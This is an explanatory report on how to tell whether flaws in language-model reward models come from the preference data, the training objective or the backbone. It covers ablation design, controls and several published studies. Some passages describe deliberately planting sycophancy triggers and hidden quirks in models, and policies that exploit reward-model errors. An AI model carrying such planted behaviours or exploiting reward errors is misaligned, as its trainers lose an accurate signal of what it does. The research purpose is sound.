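# Data, objective or model: finding the source of flaws in reward models

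## What is a reward model, and what are its dataset, objective and model class?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score, meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response to others for the same prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models, including the ones behind chatbots. Many reward models have the same flaws. They tend to score long, heavily formatted, flattering or overconfident answers higher than plainer answers that are just as good, and a language model trained on these scores then produces more such answers.

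A flaw in a reward model could come from the dataset of preferences, the objective that training minimises, or the model class, which is roughly the underlying pretrained language model plus the way it produces a score. It matters in practice which one is responsible, because collecting new data, changing the loss function and switching to another pretrained model are different jobs that take very different amounts of effort.

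### Why developers learn the reward

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, which is not the same as answering well. To improve its answers by reinforcement learning, developers need to score the quality of each one. Sometimes a program can do this by checking the final answer to a maths problem or running unit tests on code. But simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. For example, nobody has a rule for judging whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable.

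People can still compare two answers, and the standard method uses these comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In the last step, these scores play the role that a game's score plays in ordinary reinforcement learning. But they are estimates, so optimisation will exploit their errors as well as what they get right.

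Each example in the dataset is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses. A person or another AI system labels one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The label records which response was preferred, but not why. If the chosen response is both more accurate and longer, the pair is equally consistent with a preference for accuracy and a preference for length.

### From language model to score

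A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector, the hidden state, for each one. Normally a final layer uses that vector to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a scalar head, a small linear layer that turns the hidden state at the last token into one number. The network below the head is called the backbone, and it starts with its pretrained weights. For example, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) adds a randomly initialised head to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and to Gemma 2 27B, language models from Meta and Google. The head has a few thousand weights and the backbone has billions, so when reward training starts, almost all of the network's weights come from earlier training on other data.

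The usual way to fit the scores goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each item has a hidden positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is an unrestricted score, gives

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Training makes the observed choices as likely as possible under this formula, which amounts to minimising the average of the Bradley-Terry loss over all pairs:

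loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, gave a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer scored 4.48, a copy made false by changing one word scored 4.47, and a longer version of the false answer scored 4.66. If the correct answer were the chosen one in a training pair and the long false answer the rejected one, the score difference would be −0.18. The formula would then give the right choice a probability of 0.455 and a loss of 0.787, compared with a loss of 0.693 if the scores were equal.

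The slope of the loss determines how strongly the pair affects the weights. The size of the slope with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability of the right choice, here 0.545, and a training step on this pair raises the correct answer's score relative to the other. If the difference had been +3, the probability would be 0.953, the loss 0.049 and the slope 0.047, and the pair would barely affect training. Adding 100 to both scores would change none of these figures. Only differences matter, so a score of 4.66 means nothing without another response's score to compare it with. The formula also makes assumptions about how people choose, and these can fail no matter how much data there is.

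### The three possible sources, defined

The dataset consists of the prompts, the responses, the labels and the proportions of different kinds of response pair. Researchers can change each of these separately. For example, they can relabel the same responses, rewrite the responses but keep the labels, or give some pairs more weight.

The objective is the quantity that training minimises: the loss plus any regularisers, which are terms that discourage certain solutions regardless of the data. A common regulariser is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used the Bradley-Terry loss with a weight decay of 0.001 and also tried seven other losses. These included a hinge loss, which is zero once the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin, and a focal loss, which emphasises pairs that the model orders wrongly or only narrowly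 gets right.

Some changes to the objective also require different data. A regression reward model learns to predict ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, so it needs rated responses, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss needs only the preferred response in each pair. Learning rate, batch size and the number of passes through the data are not part of the objective under this definition, but they affect which solution training reaches, so an experiment on the objective has to hold them fixed. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, attribute a reward model's bias jointly to the training distribution and the "learning process", which is broader than the objective because it includes the optimiser as well as the loss.

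The model class is the backbone with its pretrained weights, plus the read-out, which is how a score is obtained from the backbone. The most common read-out is a scalar head. Generative reward models instead write a judgement in words. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one that lists the differences between two responses, derives criteria from them and then names a winner. A language model's own log-probabilities can also be used as scores, which makes the model an implicit reward model.

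Researchers often say "architecture" when they mean model class, which causes confusion. Strictly, an architecture is a design that specifies the number of layers, their width and how they connect. But researchers rarely pretrain a backbone just to compare reward models. They usually download one, and replacing Llama with Gemma changes the layers, the way text is split into tokens, the pretraining data and the later instruction training together.

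The initial weights alone can make a large difference, even when the architecture is the same. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. The reward model trained from the version that had only been pretrained scored 72.9. The one trained from Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 83.2, and the one trained from a version that the Tulu 3 project had fine-tuned on example answers scored 84.2. Malik and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also found that the resulting reward model depended on the stage of post-training from which they took a Llama or Qwen backbone.

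Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained Llama and Gemma backbones on identical preference data with identical settings and still found lasting differences in which words the reward models scored highly. This result points to the backbone as the source, but it does not by itself show whether the architecture or the pretraining text caused the differences. A claim that every architecture has a flaw should therefore be read as covering only the combinations of architecture and pretrained weights that were tested.

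### The Skywork preference data

Several experiments in this field use the Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset, which Liu and colleagues assembled from seven public collections in 2024. The first version has 81,973 pairs of responses. People labelled only 13,930 of them, or 17 percent, and GPT-4 labelled 8,504. The remaining 59,539, nearly three quarters, come from the Magpie collections of synthetic conversations, in which scores from an earlier reward model, ArmoRM, determined which response was chosen and which was rejected.

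Models also influenced the selection of pairs. The team ranked the Magpie pairs by average ArmoRM score and kept the top 30 percent in maths and in coding but only the top 10 percent of everything else, so maths and coding make up about 64 percent of the Magpie part. ArmoRM often rated answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama above those by its 70-billion-parameter relatives, so the team suspected a bias and manually subtracted small constants to correct for it. From a safety collection, they kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their own reward model ordered correctly. A flaw that comes from Skywork's data may therefore have started in an older reward model and been passed on through its labels. Papers that use the dataset do not always make this clear. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes the chosen responses in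 a 2,500-pair subset as "human-chosen".

Most later work uses version 0.2, which leaves out roughly 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Wang and colleagues count 77,012 pairs in it. They dropped 2,504 of these because their pipeline had cut the text off before the end of the prompt, leaving the two sides identical. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied four reward models trained on v0.2, two with Gemma backbones and two with Llama. Liu and colleagues used it as the seed for a far larger collection, and also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. This overlap makes results easier to compare, but a flaw found in several of these models may be a single flaw in the data they share.

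### What counts as a flaw

A flaw in a reward model is a measured, systematic departure of its scores from a stated target. A correlation between score and length is not enough to show a flaw, because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the link between reward and length reflects real informativeness and should not be removed. If the target is answer quality, the model is flawed when its scores rise with length among answers of equal quality.

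To isolate one feature, researchers write counterfactual pairs, two responses that differ in that feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else. A language model asked to make an answer wordier may also fix a typo or change the tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two rewrites. A language model first adds the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The method compares these two rewrites, so the side effects they share largely cancel.

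Bharadwaj and colleagues built such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority as the target. They report skew, the share of pairs in which the response with more of the feature gets the higher score, and miscalibration, the share in which the model and the human majority disagree.

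The reward models tested favoured the list-formatted response 89.5 percent of the time, but they disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of those pairs, because people mostly liked the lists too. For vagueness and jargon, the disagreement exceeded 50 percent. The reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, but their miscalibration, or rate of disagreement with people, was still about 40 percent. Both measures are needed because if people and a model each favour the flattering answer in half the pairs, they can match on skew and still disagree on every pair. Human preferences are also an imperfect target, since a reward model that copied people's weakness for flattery exactly would count as flawless.

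RM-Bench judges responses by correctness or, on safety prompts, by whether they rightly answer or refuse. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues prepared a good and a bad response, each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown such as headings and lists. Pairing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three splits.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
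|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Chosen: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Chosen: detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The better response has the richer style on the Easy split, the same style as the worse response on Normal, and the plainer style on Hard. Guessing would score 50 percent on each split. A Gemma 2 9B reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on Skywork v0.2 scored 87.6 on Easy, 70.6 on Normal and 42.4 on Hard, averaged over five runs. All three splits use the same prompts and the same underlying good and bad answers, but in different styles. On Easy, the better response is never concise and the worse response is never in Markdown. On Hard, the better response is never in Markdown and the worse response is never concise. The 45-point drop from Easy to Hard therefore roughly measures how much style affects the model's accuracy. The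 effect varies a great deal by subject. Hard accuracy was 21.4 in maths, but 96.9 on harmful prompts that call for a refusal. Models also don't always favour richer styles. In the 2024 tests, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct did better on Hard (69.4) than on Easy (57.5).

The Hard split isolates the effect of length less well than counterfactual pairs do, because GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, which removed information as well as words. The difference in length also varies by subject. In chat, a concise correct answer averages 40 tokens and a wrong one with Markdown averages 489, while in code the averages are 503 and 658.

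Scores below chance on Hard were common in 2024, when the original Skywork reward model on Llama 3.1 8B reached 46.6. A year later, Liu and colleagues reported 93.5 with the same backbone and Bradley-Terry loss. They had replaced the 80,000 pairs with more than 26 million, most of them carefully curated, but they had also changed the batch size and learning-rate schedule. The data are the obvious explanation for the improvement, but this comparison alone cannot establish it.

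## What does it mean for one of the three to cause a flaw, and which ablations can show it?

The dataset, objective or model class causes a flaw in a reward model if changing that factor alone changes the flaw. This definition is more useful than asking whether a factor contributes at all, because every reward model needs all three, so all three trivially contribute to every flaw. An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of training and holds the rest fixed.

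Under this definition a flaw can have several causes, because several separate changes might each remove it. Whether one of the three counts as a cause also depends on what replaces it. For example, "the loss does not cause length bias" is a claim only about the losses someone tried, on a particular dataset with particular backbones.

### A worked example: length at 60 to 40

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs of equally good responses that differ only in length, and people choose the longer response in 60 percent of them. Wang and colleagues cite similar rates, from 56 to 63 percent, across open preference datasets, although the responses in those pairs also differ in quality. In this example, the reward model should give equally good responses equal scores.

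Let d be the longer response's score minus the shorter one's. The average Bradley-Terry loss over these pairs is

L(d) = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d).

The slope of the loss is σ(d) − 0.6, which reaches zero when d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. A network with this gap has fitted the data correctly, since it predicts that people choose the longer response 60 percent of the time, as they do. But developers use the scores, and a gap of 0.405 ranks the longer response first in every pair. Learning the gap lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.673, so a short training run may end well before the network reaches it.

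Suppose we replace the loss with the squared error between d and a label that is +1 if people chose the longer response and −1 if they chose the shorter one. The best d is then the average label, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This gap has the same sign as before, so the longer response still comes first every time.

Next, we return to the Bradley-Terry loss and change the model class. The calculation doesn't depend on the network, so any backbone and read-out that can detect which response is longer, and score the two differently, will reach a gap of 0.405 with enough training. Finally, if we balance the data so that people choose the longer response in exactly half the pairs, the best gap is 0 under either loss.

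The dataset is therefore a cause of this flaw. Changing the model class made no difference, and changing the loss altered the size of the gap but not the ranking.

The two losses put scores on different scales, so the drop in the length gap from 0.405 to 0.2 does not mean that squared error halves the flaw. Suppose that in another group of pairs one response is clearly better and people choose it 90 percent of the time. The quality gap for these pairs is ln 9 = 2.197 under Bradley-Terry and 0.8 under squared error. The length gap is 18 percent of the quality gap under Bradley-Terry and 25 percent under squared error, so by this measure squared error makes the flaw worse. Comparisons between losses need a measure that does not depend on scale, such as this ratio or the share of pairs in which the longer response scores higher.

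A different change to the objective, adding a penalty of λ|d| on the equal-quality pairs, would remove the flaw completely. At d = 0 the Bradley-Terry loss falls with a slope of 0.1, so any λ of 0.1 or more holds the gap at exactly zero. The objective is then also a cause, even though the squared-error swap suggested otherwise.

### Crossing the three factors

Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point takes few training runs, but it only shows each factor's effect near that starting point. A full factorial design trains a model for every combination of settings. Two datasets, two losses and two backbones give eight combinations.

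The results below are invented. Each entry is the percentage of equal-quality pairs in which the longer response gets the higher score, averaged over several runs, so 50 means no length bias. The entries are below the 100 percent given by the idealised calculation because a real network's scores also depend on other differences between responses.

| Dataset | Loss | Backbone A | Backbone B |
|---|---|---|---|
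| 60/40 | Bradley-Terry | 90 | 86 |
| 60/40 | Squared error | 74 | 70 |
| Balanced | Bradley-Terry | 54 | 50 |
| Balanced | Squared error | 54 | 50 |

The main effect of a factor is the average of all entries at one setting minus the average at the other. It is 28 points for the dataset (the 60/40 entries average 80 and the balanced ones 52), 8 points for the loss (70 against 62) and 4 points for the backbone (68 against 64).

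The 8-point effect of the loss is an average over the two datasets. With 60/40 data, Bradley-Terry produces 16 points more bias than squared error on both backbones, and with balanced data the two losses tie. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. Its size is 16 − 0 = 16 points, although some textbooks halve the figure. The same interaction appears when the dataset changes, since balancing removes 36 points of bias under Bradley-Terry but only 20 under squared error. The backbone doesn't interact with either factor, and switching it changes the bias by 4 points in every case.

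Changing each factor alone, starting from the top left entry, reduces the figure by 36, 16 and 4 points, which add up to 56. Changing all three together reduces it by only 40, from 90 to 50. So it makes no sense to ask what percentage of this flaw comes from the data and what percentage from the loss. Someone who started from balanced data would conclude that the loss doesn't matter.

Some published experiments vary both the data and the objective. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* plants a misleading correlation in the training data at a strength of 10 or 90 percent and tests each strength with three training methods. These are supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model directly to preference pairs; and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. No method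 was the most robust on every task. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context.

Interactions can also involve the size of the backbone. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 language models with several preference losses and tested them on school maths problems. With 3 billion parameters, the model trained with SimPO scored 9.1 points below the one trained with DPO (6.9 against 16.0). With 7 billion, the SimPO model scored 2.0 points above the DPO model (85.8 against 83.9), so the interaction is about 11 points.

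All four of these runs used LoRA, which takes less compute than full training because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. To check whether LoRA explained the reversal, Li planned a two-by-two comparison of model size and training method, but full training at 7 billion parameters was too large for the hardware. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters. It is reasonable to assume the same at 7 billion, but this was not tested.

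### Controls

A difference between two runs means little unless we know how much two runs of the same recipe differ. The random seed sets the order of the data and the starting weights of a new scalar head, so researchers repeat each combination with several seeds. They can also pair runs that share a seed. Wang and colleagues trained with and without their change to the data on five seeds and calculated the standard error from the five paired differences.

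Checking that different seeds produce different training runs is worthwhile. Li discovered after the main experiments that a fault in the data sampler had made runs with different seeds identical, so the results looked perfectly stable. After the fault was fixed, DPO at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across seeds.

Testing many variants also produces false discoveries. Li compared 19 alternatives with DPO, using five seeds each, and lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/19, or 0.0026, to account for this. The best alternative beat DPO by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, which would have been significant if Li had tested only that alternative. The difference missed the lower threshold, but that isn't good evidence that the two losses perform equally well.

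**Tuning.** Different losses need different training settings. At a score gap of zero, the loss on a single pair has a slope of magnitude 0.5 under Bradley-Terry and 2 under squared error. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, squared error would therefore start with steps four times as large. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, reduce this difference. Running more seeds does not fix a badly chosen learning rate. In control tasks, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that results varied more with hyperparameters than with the seed.

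*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a reasonable protocol. Within each task, it gives every method the same number of tuning trials, each at a fifth of the full training budget. It then trains each method's best setting at the full budget with three seeds, and reports only those runs. Researchers studying flaws should tune for accuracy on held-out preferences. If they tune each loss to minimise the flaw, the tuning itself becomes a debiasing method, and they can't separate its effect from the effect of the loss.

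Balancing a dataset usually changes more than the balance, so the comparison model's training data should match those other changes. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs of equally good responses, with the longer response chosen in 6,000. Discarding 2,000 of those 6,000 balances the set but also makes it 20 percent smaller. The comparison set should therefore also lose 2,000 pairs, picked at random so that the split stays at 60/40. Another way to balance the set is to flip the labels of 1,000 pairs in which people chose the longer response. The matching control flips 500 labels in each direction, which changes the same number of labels without altering the split.

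*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) takes matching further. It compares four ways of building preference pairs, using the same 1,513 prompts, candidate responses, backbone, DPO settings and three seeds for each. One of the four picks two responses at random and randomly labels one as chosen. This negative control measures what DPO training does when the labels contain no preference information.

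Balancing a whole dataset for length is cruder than balancing only the equal-quality pairs, because it removes useful information along with the bias. According to earlier work that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, balancing the whole dataset lowers overall preference accuracy and more than doubles the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

A flaw that remains after balancing only the equal-quality pairs may still come from the data. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* shows mathematically, for a simple class of models, that preference training picks up an irrelevant feature in two ways. Chosen responses may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may correlate with the ones that matter. If longer responses tend to be better in the rest of the dataset, a network can still learn from those pairs to reward length.

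**Reversed labels.** Flipping every label in the equal-quality pairs changes the 60/40 split to 40/60 and the predicted gap to −0.405. Any part of the gap that does not reverse with the labels must come from elsewhere, such as the other pairs or the pretrained backbone. Suppose the gap is +0.5 with the original labels and −0.3 with the flipped ones. If the contributions simply add, 0.4 of the original gap comes from these labels, and the remaining 0.1, which also favours longer responses, does not.

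Random labels are a weaker test. Adding 10,000 randomly labelled pairs to the original 10,000 moves the split to 55/45 and the gap to 0.201. No finite number of such pairs would bring the gap to zero, but adding 10,000 pairs with a 40/60 split would. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) makes the same distinction for style bias, which randomly labelled pairs only shrink but pairs with inverted labels and the right weight can cancel, at least at the start of training. Cancelling the bias depends on an assumption about the data that random labelling does not need.

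If the flaw comes from how often the training data prefers the longer response, changing that share gradually should change the flaw gradually. When the longer response is chosen in 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 percent of pairs, the Bradley-Terry reward gap between longer and shorter responses should be 0, 0.20, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.85. A series like this is harder to explain away than a single comparison, and the gap measured at 50 percent estimates how much of the gap has some other source. The gap is a better measure here than the share of pairs in which the model scores the longer response higher, because in the idealised case that share jumps from half to all as soon as the split in the data passes 50 percent.

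Researchers can also run the series under several objectives. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), for example, raises the rate of label noise step by step under three preference losses in a small linear model. With moderate noise and well-separated data, accuracy could stay close to the noise-free level.

An ablation can also reweight pairs, making some count more than others, instead of removing them. Uneven weights reduce the effective amount of data no matter which pairs they favour, so the basic control is to shuffle the same weights randomly among the pairs.

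Wang and colleagues, who reweighted the Skywork pairs to reduce length and formatting bias, ran a more specific control using weights based on length alone, matched in scale to their original weights. The length-only weights overcorrected, making accuracy higher on the Hard split of RM-Bench than on the Easy split. They also reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 far more than the original weights did. The original improvement therefore did not come only from giving less weight to pairs with long chosen answers.

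Researchers can test a whole diagnostic procedure by planting a flaw in a reward model, so that they know its cause. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) creates sycophancy by making the sentence "Yes, you are right." correlate with correct answers in the training data. A sound procedure should identify the data as the cause.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds for the same purpose. In one, an agent has to pick up a key. Most keys are yellow during training but can be any colour in the test, so a reward model may learn to reward yellow objects. The learning methods differed mainly in how many of the five seeds ended up with the wrong goal. An average would hide this, so it makes sense to report the number of flawed runs as well. But planted flaws like this are cruder than most natural ones, and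 a procedure that finds a stock phrase may still miss a mild preference for length.

### Changes that bring other changes with them

Some factors are hard to change alone. If annotators rate responses for a regression reward model and compare them for a Bradley-Terry one, any difference between the models could come from the question the annotators answered.

The usual way round this is to collect ratings and convert them into choices. The conversion loses information, since a pair rated 5 and 1 becomes the same kind of choice as a pair rated 4 and 3. It helps to train a third model with squared error on the +1 and −1 labels from the worked example. This model differs from the Bradley-Terry model only in its loss, and from the regression model only in how much information its labels contain. Li's comparison of supervised fine-tuning with the preference losses also changes the data and the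 objective together. Fine-tuning used reference solutions, while the preference losses used pairs that the model had generated, so this part of the ranking reflects both differences.

Swapping the backbone can also change the data, because two backbones with different tokenisers may cut off different responses at the same token limit. Keeping only the pairs that fit within the limit under both tokenisers avoids this.

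Using other people's finished models can also make it hard to isolate a cause. Christian and colleagues examined whether large amounts of preference data would remove the differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Alongside their own models, which used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, they plotted public ones whose objective included a regulariser that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text. The public models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences. The backbone's effect may be very lasting, or the regulariser may preserve it, and this comparison cannot show which. Christian and colleagues say that finding out would take more targeted experiments.

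### Distractor features in simulated robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, an early systematic study of this kind, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots instead of language models. They chose tasks with a known true reward, such as moving an arm to a target or feeding a patient with a spoon, so they could label each input as causal if it affected that reward and as a distractor if it didn't. In the arm task, the distance to the target and the force at the joints are causal, while the joint angles and the speed of rotation are distractors.

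They generated robot movements of varying quality, labelled pairs of them using the true reward, and trained a small network with the Bradley-Terry model. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one. The results with 52,326 preference pairs were as follows.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
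|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A low success rate could also mean that reinforcement learning had failed to find good behaviour. Tien and colleagues checked this by scoring both robots with the learned reward. In the reaching task, the robot trained on that reward scored 45.0, while the far more successful robot scored 3.4. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimised the learned reward well, and the fault was in the reward itself. The arm had learned to spin quickly because rotation speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

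They then varied one factor at a time. Performance on the reaching task improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors they removed. This report treats removing distractors as a change to both the dataset and the model class, because it alters what each example contains and what the network can read. Larger networks did not reliably help. One matched the true reward more closely on the training data but less closely on the states the robot visited later.

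Removing distractors from the feeding task did not help, although its reward model also had a flaw that came from the data. Nearly all the training movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network had learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head earned even more reward. That distance is a causal feature, so removing distractors left it in place. An ablation that changes nothing rules out only what it removed, which here was the distractors and not the data as a whole.

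The study also found a real interaction between label noise and distractors. The noise came from a simulated annotator who sometimes chose the worse movement, mislabelling just under 3 percent of pairs. It made the rewards less reliable, especially when distractors were present. One measure of this is KL divergence, a statistical distance that here shows how far the trained robot's behaviour moved from the training data. In the feeding task, noise raised this distance from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. Noise therefore added about 8.5 with distractors and 1.1 without, and the interaction is the difference, 7.4. All these experiments used the same Bradley-Terry objective, so they do not show what would have happened with another loss.

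### The same quirk from different training

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) varied the objective, the data and the backbone in a single study. A model organism is a language model that researchers train to have a known odd behaviour, or quirk. The study used three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

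The team trained each quirk in seven ways on two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Six of these used DPO on preference pairs, imitation of chat transcripts, or further training on documents that mention the quirk indirectly, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh added the quirk to less than 2.5 percent of the preference data in a model's original DPO training.

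The team measured how easily interpretability tools could find the quirk inside the model. One of these tools, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. A strong quirk might be easier to find regardless of the training method, so the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the seven versions showed the quirk about equally often. Nearly all showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the version with the quirk in its original training.

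Large differences remained, but the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another and sometimes between backbones. Only the version with the quirk in its original training was fairly consistent, with the lowest or second-lowest scores on two of the tools. Mixing in unrelated data had no dependable effect. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. Because these factors interact, a study with one quirk and one backbone could have reached a clear conclusion that a study with a different quirk or backbone would contradict.

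As a control, the team scored each model for quirks it did not have, to estimate how often the tools would seem to find a quirk by chance. For the cake facts, they also repeated training with three data orderings and found that results varied much less between orderings than between training methods. They did not do this for the other two quirks, which were easier to find.

The study cannot show which objective produces a quirk most readily, because the team matched the quirk's strength across objectives. Researchers studying reward models would have the same problem if they adjusted each model until all of them had the same length bias and then asked which loss causes length bias.

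The matching also made the training runs differ in other ways. For the cake facts in OLMo, training without unrelated data took 2,688 examples with DPO, 3,584 with transcripts and 960 with documents, while the version that learned the quirk in its original training used 378,301 examples at a quarter of the learning rate. DPO and transcripts give the cleanest comparison of objectives, because Szablewski and colleagues built the transcripts from the prompts and chosen responses in the DPO pairs, but DPO also trained on the rejected responses, which the transcripts leave out.

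## What does it show when every architecture has the same flaw?

Suppose five reward models, built on five different backbones, all score longer answers above equally good shorter ones. One odd backbone is unlikely to be the cause. But if the models share both their preference data and their loss function, either could explain the result equally well.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. For each explanation, we multiply its prior (the probability we gave it before seeing the evidence) by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. We then divide each product by the sum of the products to get the posterior, the explanation's probability after seeing the evidence.

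The numbers in this example are invented. Before comparing backbones, we assign a probability of 0.5 to the flaw coming from the data, 0.3 to the objective and 0.2 to the individual backbone. We then train five reward models on different backbones with the same data and objective, and all five have the flaw. The chance of this result is 0.9 if the source is the data or the objective, and 0.1 if it is a peculiarity of one backbone.

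| Source | Prior | Chance of the flaw in all five | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Objective | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Individual backbone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The individual backbone is now unlikely to be the source of the flaw, with a probability of 0.1. The data and the objective have become more probable only because they share the probability the backbone lost, and the odds between them are still 5 to 3 in favor of the data. Testing more backbones would not help decide between them. Even if the backbone's probability fell to zero, the probability that the data is the source could not rise above 0.625.

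Changing the loss is more useful. Suppose the flaw has a 0.9 chance of remaining after we retrain with a different loss if the data or the backbone is the source, but a 0.2 chance if the objective is. If we retrain and the flaw remains, the posteriors become 0.85 for the data, 0.11 for the objective and 0.04 for the backbone.

The calculation assumes that the flaw has only one source. A flaw that arises only when a particular dataset is combined with a particular loss would also appear in all five models, and replication could not distinguish it from the other two cases.

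The figure of 0.1 also depends on the backbones being largely independent. If they were all pretrained on much the same web pages, they may have picked up the same tendency before reward training began. With 0.7 in place of 0.1, the posteriors are 0.52 for the data, 0.31 for the objective and 0.16 for the backbone, whose prior was 0.2. Replication is then very weak evidence about whether the flaw comes from pretraining.

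A flaw that appears in every model can still be larger with some backbones than with others. Llama and Gemma reward models can differ even when they are trained on the same data with the same loss, so it makes sense to measure how large the flaw is in each model as well as whether it appears.

### What supposedly different models share

Reward models from different developers can still have a lot in common:

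- **Preference data.** Reward models with different backbones may all learn from the same collection, such as Skywork's.
- **The loss.** Bradley-Terry is the usual choice, so a comparison of public reward models may barely vary the objective.
- **Pretraining text.** Developers of backbones draw heavily on the same public internet.
- **Synthetic data from the same teachers.** Reward models trained on Skywork's data partly imitate ArmoRM, which supplied most of the labels. Backbones can also share a teacher if their developers fine-tune them on answers from the same larger model.
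- **The transformer design.** Llama, Gemma and Qwen are all transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to pass information between tokens. Comparing them tests differences in detail, such as the number of layers, but not the overall design.
- **The benchmark.** If rewrites that should only add length also make answers clearer, every good reward model will appear to have a length bias.

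A faulty benchmark is a fourth possible explanation, besides the data, objective and model class. Suppose we give it a prior of 0.1, reduce each of the other three priors by a tenth to make room, and again assume a 0.9 chance that a faulty benchmark would show the flaw in all five models. Its posterior is then 0.12, so seeing the flaw in all five makes a faulty benchmark slightly more likely. Checking the test items by hand would be more useful than adding a sixth model.

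### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models' errors overlap. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, covering 349 models on Hugging Face's and 71 on Stanford's Helm.

Overall agreement would be a poor measure, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Helm questions have three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs actually agreed 60 percent of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent by chance.

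On Hugging Face, models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. But an average pair that shared neither still agreed roughly 40 percent of the time, so most of the agreement beyond chance comes from something else. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for developer and architecture. Strong models from different companies may therefore be less independent than they look.

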